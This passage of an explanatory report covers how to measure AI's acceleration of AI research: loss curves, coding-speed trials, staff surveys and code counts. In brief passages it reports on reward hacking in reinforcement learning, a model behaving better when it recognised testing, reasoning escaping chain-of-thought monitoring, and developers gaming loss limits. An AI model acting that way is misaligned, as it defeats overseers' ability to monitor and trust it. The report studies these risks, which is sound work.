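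OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Because every model predicted the same text, the small sample is more likely to shift the whole curve than to bend it. The curve could bend if newer models had learned from more code like OpenAI's own, which would improve their predictions on this text more than their predictions in general. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

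### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan responded on December 4 by publishing the loss curve of Anthropic's models. Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so 0.237 for a Claude model is not better than 0.761 for a GPT model. Only the shapes of the curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains. Kaplan also gave scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal index. 机器之心 lists these figures:

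| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's scale** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model (August 2026) | 0.238 | 175.8 |
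| Unreleased model (September 2026) | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model (November 2026) | 0.225 | 186.3 |
| **OpenAI's scale** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI models in their public configuration, so the measured AECI gap between the two companies may be too large. The October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is commonly called Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, according to *The Epoch Brief*, although 机器之心 dates it to September.

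The training loss of Anthropic's released models fell only slightly faster after April 2026 than before. It fell by 0.020 a year from Claude 1 (March 2023, 0.313) to Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026, 0.250), and by 0.022 a year from then until Fable 5.2 in November. This hardly supports 机器之心's description of Anthropic's curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026.

Measuring to the unreleased November model instead gives a slope of 0.043 a year, but that compares a released model's release date with an internal model's date. In August, Anthropic already had an internal model whose loss nearly matched that of Fable 5.2, which came out three months later. If the unreleased November model also took three months to come out, the slope since April would be 0.030 a year, about 50% steeper than before. METR also finds that Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than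 OpenAI's. It suggests that some of the difference arises because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

This gives some support to gw's account, because the sevenfold break occurred at OpenAI, the company whose pretraining had stalled. Anthropic's smaller change could still reflect help from AI, but a few models over seven months are not enough to show it.

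### Why the indices did not break

The ECI and METR's own index did not break trend when OpenAI's loss did, although METR thinks a base model's loss is probably related to at least some aspects of intelligence. On December 5, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggested that this is because the indices also reflect how well a model uses additional output tokens, which pretraining loss does not. Their explanation is a hypothesis, presented in a note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

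Suppose an index rises by 14 points a year. In the first year, better use of output tokens contributes 12 points and better prediction contributes 2. In the second, they contribute 4 and 10. Progress in prediction is five times as fast in the second year, but the index rises by the same amount.

OpenAI's models fit this pattern, because their AECI rose faster when pretraining was barely improving. It rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, which came out within a year of each other, with almost no change in loss. It rose by 27 points between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out 19 months later, while the loss fell by 0.141.

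The weak point of the hypothesis is that it requires progress in using tokens to slow at about the time that progress in prediction speeds up, and by about the right amount. That might happen if OpenAI moved staff and compute from reinforcement learning to pretraining. One could test the hypothesis by scoring all of OpenAI's models with a small, fixed number of output tokens. If it is right, these scores should start rising faster in early 2026.

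A simpler possibility is that OpenAI's acceleration is hard to see in an index of the whole frontier because Anthropic's models led for part of the year.

### Loss as a shared limit

Pachocki proposes shared limits at which developers would stop until they could monitor their models well enough, and loss has practical advantages as a basis for those limits. It summarizes a broad range of abilities in one number and does not saturate as easily as a benchmark. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when they do not yet have a finished agent to contain. A limit on loss is harder to get around than a limit on training compute, because a more efficient method lowers the loss even if the compute stays the same. METR's Cotra called loss a natural basis for limits in many schemes for pacing AI development.

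OpenAI says a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and the company expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. The unreleased model has a loss of 0.732. OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the slope METR found after February, in seven months at the average pace since GPT-3.5, and in a year and a half at the pre-2026 slope. But nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, as Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, so a threshold chosen in advance might take effect too late or hold up harmless models.

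Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for limiting AI development, mainly because it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. A limit set at GPT-4.5's loss would have allowed o3, which had a higher loss but scored 12 points more on the AECI. Kaplan says loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A low loss can therefore justify stopping development, but developers would need other evidence to show that a model with a high loss is safe to develop further.

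A limit would also give developers a reason to change the number. Kaplan describes several ways to raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model:

- changing how the learning rate, the size of each training adjustment, declines at the end of pretraining;
- adding a second training objective, or replacing next-token prediction with another method, such as text diffusion;
- letting the format of the test text drift away from that of the training data.

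Customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss, so a developer loses almost nothing by making it worse. Lowering a capability score hurts the developer more, because it has to sell a worse product or misreport the results, which auditors can check for. The difference is less clear for an unreleased model, which a developer can test half-heartedly without losing sales.

Kaplan's third objection is that a cap could make development more dangerous. Developers might put a smaller base model through much heavier reinforcement learning, or move ordinary next-token prediction into the later stage, where the limit would not count it. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flaw in the scoring of one can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal. Kaplan supports the objection with misalignment scores from automated audits of four models that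 went through this stage together. Lower is better:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, since Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognizing that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison is also indirect, because it shows that larger base models scored better after similar training, while the worry is about small base models after much heavier training.

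There is, however, a safety argument for limiting loss. Developers monitor many models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. OpenAI found that as models' loss falls, they can do more tasks without writing anything out, so a limit might help keep dangerous reasoning visible. Kaplan accepts that this risk is real, but replies that the monitoring models can improve along with pretraining, and thinks a limit on pretraining alone is more dangerous.

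A cap might also fail to slow research for long. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Kaplan's point that developers could use the wait to find better training methods, and could move through the next range of loss faster than before once the limit rose.

Even a developer that wanted to comply would need a common scale. Mowshowitz notes that data, token vocabularies and training methods all affect the score, and suggests starting with comparisons between models from the same company. Developers could agree on a shared test text, but they would have to keep it and anything much like it out of their training data.

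The two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests, since Pachocki's limits already allow for other measurements. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether those models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has separately proposed that developers wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for capability research, to allow time for testing. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to staff's, who could check loss and capability scores on unreleased models.

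## Randomized trials of coding speed

Coding uplift measures how much AI speeds up programmers while research is still under way, before any gain affects a training run or a benchmark score. Comparing how long programmers take on tasks with and without AI can be misleading, because they choose AI for the tasks that suit it. If a programmer gives AI the half-hour jobs and does the two-hour jobs by hand, the tasks done with AI will take a quarter as long even if AI saves no time.

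In a randomized trial, a coin flip, not the programmer, decides whether AI is allowed on each task, so hard and easy tasks fall into both groups about equally. With enough tasks, a clear difference in average time must come from AI.

### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial of coding speed at METR. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old on average and had more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

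Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether to allow or forbid generative AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers reported how long they worked on each task, including revisions after code review. They also recorded their screens. On the tasks with recordings, AI increased working time by 24% according to the developers' reports and by 25% according to the recordings, so misreporting does not explain the result.

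METR estimated the effect with a regression, which allows for differences in how hard the tasks were:

log *T* = α + β × AI + δ × log *F*

*T* is the time the task took, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI use and 0 if not. For two tasks with the same forecast, *e*^β is the ratio of the time with AI to the time without. METR estimated β at about 0.17, which means tasks took about 19% longer with AI (*e*^0.17 ≈ 1.19). Without adjusting for the forecasts, the average times differed by 34%, partly because the 136 tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder than the 110 without.

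Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval of +2% to +39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers were reasonably good at estimating how long tasks would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They also ranked the tasks correctly by how much AI would help, but were too optimistic about all of them. AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they forecast the largest savings, and the slowdown grew steadily as the forecast savings shrank.

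Developers lost some of the time dealing with bad suggestions. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one reported wasting at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before starting again by hand. In the recordings of tasks with AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task that developers knew best, and many said the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of the project.

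A common objection to the result is that the developers lacked practice with Cursor. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours seemed to save about 25% of their time, but a second developer later told METR that they'd had over 100 hours of experience. With that developer's tasks included, the saving for experienced users fell to roughly zero, though two developers are too few to show whether experience helps.

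The trial is good evidence only about experts working in large, familiar codebases with the tools of early 2025. Even in that setting, the lower end of the interval is close to zero, and it would be closer still if METR had also accounted for the uncertainty from sampling 16 developers. The tools have since changed a great deal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, while the leading models of November 2026 could complete week-long tasks.

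The gap between perceived and measured speed is a more lasting result than the 19% slowdown itself, because it doesn't depend on that exact figure. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that the slowdown was plausible for the tasks METR tested, and now has less trust in the feeling that AI speeds up work.

### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as developers were starting to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR (2026) published the raw estimates in February. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%) and the new developers 4% less (−15% to +9%).

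Both intervals include zero, so neither group's result alone shows that AI saved time. The change since the first trial is somewhat clearer. If the two trials were independent samples of similar developers, a change from +19% to −18% would happen by chance only about one time in 40. METR nevertheless considers the data unreliable for estimating the size of any speed-up, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

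More developers now refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more of them to refuse. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

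In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 5% on seven of them and by 75% on the other three.

| | By hand | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven ordinary tasks | 14 hours | 13.3 hours | 5% |
| Three tasks that suit AI | 6 hours | 1.5 hours | 75% |
| All ten | 20 hours | 14.8 hours | 26% |

If the developer submits only the seven ordinary tasks, the trial will measure a saving of about 5%. If a second developer with the same workload saves half the time on every task, and therefore refuses to take part, AI saves the two developers 38% of their time overall, but the trial still measures 5%. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks that developers submit, but it can't correct for the tasks they withhold.

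Some developers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If they gave up on the longest tasks, working without AI would look faster than it was. The regression corrects for this only to the extent that the developers' forecasts captured the tasks' difficulty.

Timing tasks also became harder, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. Suppose two tasks take an hour each by hand, and a developer with two agents finishes both in 70 minutes. Recording 70 minutes for each task would show a 17% slowdown, even though the developer did two hours' work. Recording only the minutes of attention each task received could overstate AI's benefit if the developer counted some of the supervision as breaks or other work.

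METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. That seems likely, though developers' refusals to join are weaker evidence for it than they appear. Developers decide whether to join based on how much they believe AI helps, and in the first trial they were wrong about even the direction of the effect. The withheld tasks are better evidence because developers had been good at identifying the tasks on which AI helped most.

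*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) looks for signs of this pattern in METR's published data. It finds a 6% time saving overall, with 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. Estimates for individual developers went up to 25%. If half the tasks and developers were missing, and they resembled the high end of those observed, the overall saving would be about 20%.

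The reanalysis gives no uncertainty intervals, and its author chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference. The 20% is also not an upper limit, because the withheld tasks may lie far outside the range of those submitted. For example, finishing a task in 2 hours instead of 20 cuts the time by 90%.

### Earlier trials and those of 2026

Most earlier trials had found that AI helped. Becker and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Peng and colleagues, in which programmers with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, built a very simple web server in 56% less time. A 2024 trial at Google by Paradis and colleagues found that AI reduced the time taken by 21%. Both trials used artificial tasks, and a simple web server resembles much of the code in models' training data.

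*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied developers' ordinary work by combining trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer. The trials gave randomly chosen developers or teams access to Copilot in 2022 and 2023. Many of those offered Copilot did not use it, so the analysis scales up the difference between the groups to estimate the effect on users. For example, if offering Copilot raises a group's output by 10% and 40% of the group use it, the estimated gain for users is 25%. Across 4,867 developers, Copilot users completed an estimated 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

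Cui and colleagues could compare developers by experience at Microsoft, where the gains went to newer and more junior staff. This fits METR's finding that AI helped experts least on familiar work. But Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, and developers can produce more of them by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this problem by defining the tasks before randomizing them. Microsoft also had an early form of METR's recruitment problem, and ended its trial in May 2023 because developers in the control group wanted Copilot too.

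Several trials published in 2026 also tested what people learn or understand. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 developers used an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, the AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that chance could easily produce. Some participants spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. On a later quiz about the library, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%.

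In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 students build a small web game. Half used an agent that edited their code, and half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The researchers compared two kinds of AI because people assigned to work without AI often use it anyway. The agent group finished faster and more accurately but understood their code much less well. When both groups then had to extend their code without the agent, the agent group did only slightly better.

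Code that its author understands poorly is not necessarily hard for others to maintain. Borg (2025) reports an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professionals, in which the median time to add a feature was 30.7% lower for AI users. New participants were then randomly assigned code written with or without AI, and extended it without using AI themselves. Both kinds of code took about the same time to extend.

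A randomized trial can still have selection bias if it measures only the people who finish. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) tested a design tool made by their employer, Figma, on 100 designers and product managers. Among those who completed the tasks, the AI group took about 20% less time. If the tool also enabled slower people to finish, they would raise the AI group's average time and hide part of the benefit.

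These percentages are hard to compare. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures in research on coding assistants, of which a typical study used five. Even "20% faster" can mean 20% more output or 20% less time, and the latter is a coding uplift of 1/0.8, or 1.25. Converting the results of the main coding trials to the same factor gives the following:

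| Trial | AI tools | Coding uplift | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot | 2.3 | |
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot, 2022–23 | 1.26 | 1.06–1.46 |
| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor, early 2025 | 0.84 | 0.72–0.98 |
| METR, returning developers | Agents, from August 2025 | 1.22 | 0.92–1.61 |
| METR, new developers | Agents, from August 2025 | 1.04 | 0.92–1.18 |
| Shen and Tamkin | GPT-4o chat | 1.09 | |

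The order of the rows does not show a trend in AI capability. The highest figure comes from one of the oldest tools, tested on a task that suited it unusually well. Only METR's two trials used nearly the same method at different dates, but their samples differ in the ways METR describes.

### Why the trials became harder to run

A randomized trial can show how much difference particular tools make to particular people on the tasks they bring. Trials become harder to run as AI speeds people up more, because participants lose more time when they work without it. If AI makes a developer *u* times as fast, and a trial forbids it for half of the work, all the work takes (1 + *u*)/2 times as long as it would with AI throughout. That is 10% longer at an uplift of 1.2, 50% longer at 2, and three times as long at 5. The people who would lose the most time drop out first, so the measured uplift could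 stay flat while the true uplift rises.

METR's design also misses work that people do only because AI has made it quick. A developer who would never spend two days building a chart by hand might let an agent do it in ten minutes. Counting that as two days saved would overstate the benefit, since the chart was not worth two days of work, but leaving it out counts the benefit as zero.

METR has considered shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same assigned tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers then couldn't hold back individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

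An employer can solve much of the recruitment problem. Bennett and colleagues at Stanford University registered *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (2026), a one-day trial in August at a large IT services firm in India. The firm took away participants' usual AI tools for the trial, and a computer assigned 6,806 employees to no AI, a weaker Claude model, or a choice of weaker and stronger Claude models. The employees could not choose their tasks, which involved an internal application whose code had never been online. Hidden tests scored their work.

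Comparing weaker with stronger AI is also less demanding for participants than taking AI away, and it gives more direct evidence of how much each new generation of models adds. But the trial will measure points scored in a fixed time, which can't be converted directly into a coding uplift. The researchers also removed every task that the strongest model solved at its first attempt. This was reasonable, since participants could have pasted in the instructions and submitted the answer, but AI saves the most time on those tasks.

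## Surveys, code counts and work records

As trials became harder to run, researchers turned to evidence that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. They asked people how much AI helps, counted the code people produce and examined records of their work. These methods are cheap, and companies can use them internally. But they have no control group, so anyone using the results has to estimate what the same people would have done without AI.

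### Speed and value

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked instead how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

Survey answers about speed can also include work that people do only because AI has made it quick. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week building a website with AI and works as before for the rest. Building the website by hand would have taken 30 times as long. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, so the academic appears to be almost four times as fast, even though AI didn't speed up any work they would have done without it.

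METR asked about value in three ways: how long the past month's work would have taken without AI, how many copies of the respondent working without AI the team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value the respondent could have delivered without AI. METR expected the first and third answers to match. If the work would have taken two months without AI, the respondent should have been able to deliver about half the value in one month without it. The answers differed noticeably, which suggests that people find these questions hard to answer.

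On one of the value questions, the median respondent reported a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The 1.3 figure relies on respondents' memory of early 2025, when developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI helped them.

The sample is also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, while METR's staff and their acquaintances responded much more often. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff knew about the 2025 result and so gave lower, more accurate estimates, but they may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well.

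METR examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It found public output from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence, because answers varied widely and employers receive most of the value of the extra work.

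### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless, which should exclude work like the academic's website. But METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they do now, including those they took on because AI made them quick.

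Anthropic expects the true gain in March was somewhat lower. In METR's 2025 trial, developers perceived a speed-up factor of 1.25, about 1.5 times the measured 0.84. The same error would reduce Anthropic's fourfold gain to about 2.7, but there is no particular reason to expect the same error from different people using much better tools.

Later reports from Anthropic's staff are mostly anecdotes. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says the work would not otherwise have been done, so the fixes did not save the company four years of labour. By May, many employees, though not all, thought Claude's code had gone from worse than human code at the company in late 2025 to about as good.

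### A survey used to rule out risk

Anthropic used a different staff survey as safety evidence in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The model had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy, so the argument rested mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that this evidence was inadequate.

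The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and the result would have looked unanimously reassuring.

METR also objected to how Anthropic conducted the survey. Anthropic told employees in the introduction that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a stricter level in the company's safety policy. A label above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Five employees initially gave answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic followed up only with those five, which could have pressured them to change their minds. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only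 summaries of the follow-up conversations.

After the follow-ups, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR criticized Anthropic for counting this as a no and expected the company to correct it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports, in the months since the model's release, that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR's more basic objection was that the question was too narrow. Progress could speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose the research directions. Every employee could then truthfully answer that the model couldn't replace a researcher.

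This risk survey is probably biased in the opposite direction from the March poll. People tend to overestimate how much time AI saves them, but the risk survey's wording and follow-ups could have led respondents to understate what the model could do. Staff surveys therefore shouldn't all be adjusted in the same direction. METR recommends neutral wording, larger samples and answers that can express a chance below 1%. For productivity, it suggests asking managers how much more valuable their employees' work has become, since managers already have to decide whether AI tools are worth the cost.

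### Eight times as much code

Code counts don't rely on self-assessment. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged (added to the company's shared codebase) eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per person was constant from 2021 to 2024, so comparing with that whole period gives the same figure. (Anthropic gives the baseline as 2021–2025 in one place, but output was already rising in 2025.) As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the merged code, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

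Anthropic says the eightfold increase is almost certainly larger than the real gain in productivity. It also says it doesn't reward employees for writing more lines. That removes one obvious reason to inflate the count, though employees can still end up aiming for a number that their company publicizes, even without a bonus.

The figure is an average, and individual engineers may differ widely from it. In an extreme case, if nine out of ten engineers wrote twice as much code as before and the tenth wrote 62 times as much, the average would still be eight times. The count also covers the whole company, including code for customer products, which may do little for research.

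### The square root of eight

Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original time-horizon paper, tried in July 2026 to work out what the eightfold figure implies for researcher uplift. Kwa uses a production function, a formula that economists use to relate inputs to output. In the simplest version, called Cobb-Douglas, the output of research *Y* depends on the amount of code *N* and the amount of all other work *O*:

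*Y* = *N*^β × *O*^(1−β)

Here β is the share of a researcher's time that went to coding before AI. Kwa assumes that AI has not sped up any other work. If the amount of code rises by a factor *M* and the amount of other work stays the same, the researcher uplift *U* is

*U* = *M*^β

With half the time spent on coding, *U* is 8^0.5, the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

This is above the twofold limit that Amdahl's law sets when coding takes half the week. That limit assumes people keep doing the same mix of work. If every result took a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of everything else, instant coding would only double the number of results, and therefore the amount of code. Anthropic's staff wrote eight times as much. Either they have found valuable uses for the extra code, or much of it contributes nothing. Kwa's estimate depends on the first explanation being mostly right.

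### Why the answer barely moves

The Cobb-Douglas formula also makes an assumption about how well code can replace other work. Code and other work might be complements, like the frame and wheels of a bicycle, so that more of one is of little use without more of the other. Or they might be substitutes, as when a researcher runs a quick simulation instead of thinking a problem through. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution σ, which is below 1 for complements, above 1 for substitutes and exactly 1 in Cobb-Douglas. If *g* is the coding uplift (in code per hour), the general formulas for σ other than 1 are

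*U* = [β × *g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

*M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ−1)

For σ = 2 and β = 0.5, these reduce to *U* = (*g* + 1)/2 and *M* = *g*²/*U*. Setting *M* to 8 gives *g* = 4.8 and *U* = 2.9. Kwa did the same for other values:

| Elasticity σ | Code per hour | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
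| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects nearly cancel. If code and other work are complements, researchers respond to faster coding by shifting time to the other work, which is now the bottleneck. At σ = 0.5, they spend only 17% of their time coding, so they must produce 23 times as much code per hour for code output to rise eightfold. The extra code adds little in this case, but the time saved lets them do two-thirds more of everything else. If code and other work are substitutes, extra code is more valuable, and researchers spend most of their time on it. They then need to produce only 4.8 times as much per hour for the same eightfold rise, so AI has sped up their coding less.

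Kwa considers the smallest values of σ implausible, because they would require a coding uplift above 23 and leave researchers spending less than 17% of their time on code. Records of researchers' time could settle this.

The two effects nearly cancel only because *M* happens to be 8, close to the value where they balance best, *e*² (about 7.4). If code output rose to 20 times its old level, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.4 at σ = 0.5 and 6.0 at σ = 2, so the method will become less informative if the count keeps rising.

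The estimate is also much more sensitive to β than to σ. Kwa set β at 50% because that was roughly the median of the values people considered reasonable when asked. If coding took 30% of a researcher's time before AI, the Cobb-Douglas uplift would be 1.9, and if it took 70%, it would be 4.3.

AI probably doesn't speed up all code equally, either. Kwa also tried a version that separates low-stakes code, which AI speeds up a lot, from high-stakes code, which it speeds up much less. The uplift was then between 2.3 and 2.7 across the range of shares of low-stakes code that Kwa considers plausible.

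### Wordy, marginal and misdirected code

All these versions count a line of code in 2026 as equal to a line of the same kind written before AI, but AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and the ratio of lines written with AI to lines written without it had a 95% interval of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing the eightfold increase by Kwa's central estimate of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4-fold, which has a square root of 2.1. The version with two kinds of code gives 1.8 to 2.1.

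Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code by the end of 2025, and newer Claude models do not seem much wordier, so most of the later growth should be real. That argument is reasonable, but people who no longer have time to read the code may also stop trimming it. Anthropic could check by having a model delete every unnecessary line from samples of old and new code and comparing how much is left.

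Some of the extra code may work well but contribute little to research. METR's staff have used AI to build a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. They would not have written this code by hand. Kwa argues that it must have some value, because people spend time on it. If AI makes someone 25 times as fast at writing such code and they choose to spend an hour on it, each line should be worth at least a twenty-fifth of a line they would have written by hand.

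This reasoning works only if researchers spend their time where it helps research most. They may instead write code because it has become fun or convenient. Kwa's method infers the value of the extra code from people's decision to write it, so this problem is harder to fix with a correction factor than wordy code is.

METR's Nate Rush finds a twofold researcher uplift plausible, but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single measure. In Rush's example, code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, which leaves an increase of roughly 2.5 times in real code. The following table applies the square-root rule to each case:

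| Assumption | Increase in useful code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Every line is as useful as before | 8 times | 2.8 |
| Code is 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 times | 2.1 |
| Rush's example | about 2.5 times | 1.6 |
| Every line is as useful, and AI makes other work 1.3 times as productive | 8 times | 3.2 |

Kwa estimates about 2.5 and stresses that this is a personal view and that others at METR disagree. The corrections could reasonably lower the figure below 2, and help with other work could raise it above 3. Uneven use of AI would also lower it. In the extreme case where nine engineers double their output and a tenth multiplies it by 62, the square-root rule gives an average uplift of 2.1 rather than 2.8, because it gives a smaller return on each additional line.

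Kwa's method can also be used to check the March poll. Code output in that quarter was 5.8 times the old level, which implies an uplift of 2.4. For the fourfold gain that staff reported to be right, AI would also have had to make all their other work about 2.8 times as productive. Anthropic wrote in April that AI contributed mainly to engineering rather than research judgment, so the poll figure is probably too high. The company also estimated that its overall AI progress had sped up by well under a factor of two, which is compatible with Kwa's estimate because overall progress depends on compute as well as labour.

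### Sessions, agent hours and meetings

Records of how people work with agents show some of what code counts miss. In an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) used transcripts of Claude Code sessions to estimate how much time seven of its technical staff saved in January. It estimated that they worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks they did with the agent. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound and considers the true productivity gain much lower, because people give agents tasks that suit the agents. Running several agents at once may have contributed to the larger savings.

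Anthropic tracks how often Claude completes a session without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, this success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judges the sessions, and the mix of tasks changes over time. The rise could also be partly due to staff checking less of the work and therefore correcting it less often.

That concern is realistic, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. By August, agents were working six hours in interactive sessions for every hour an employee worked. This ratio does not mean agents do six times as much work as people, because the amount of work an agent does in an hour varies. If a faster model did the same tasks in half the time, the ratio would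 fall.

Wilmers and colleagues also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This rise can't be explained by the most productive people adopting AI first, but people may have adopted a tool just when a project needed a lot of code. Output also rose outside programming, in sales per salesperson and contracts processed.

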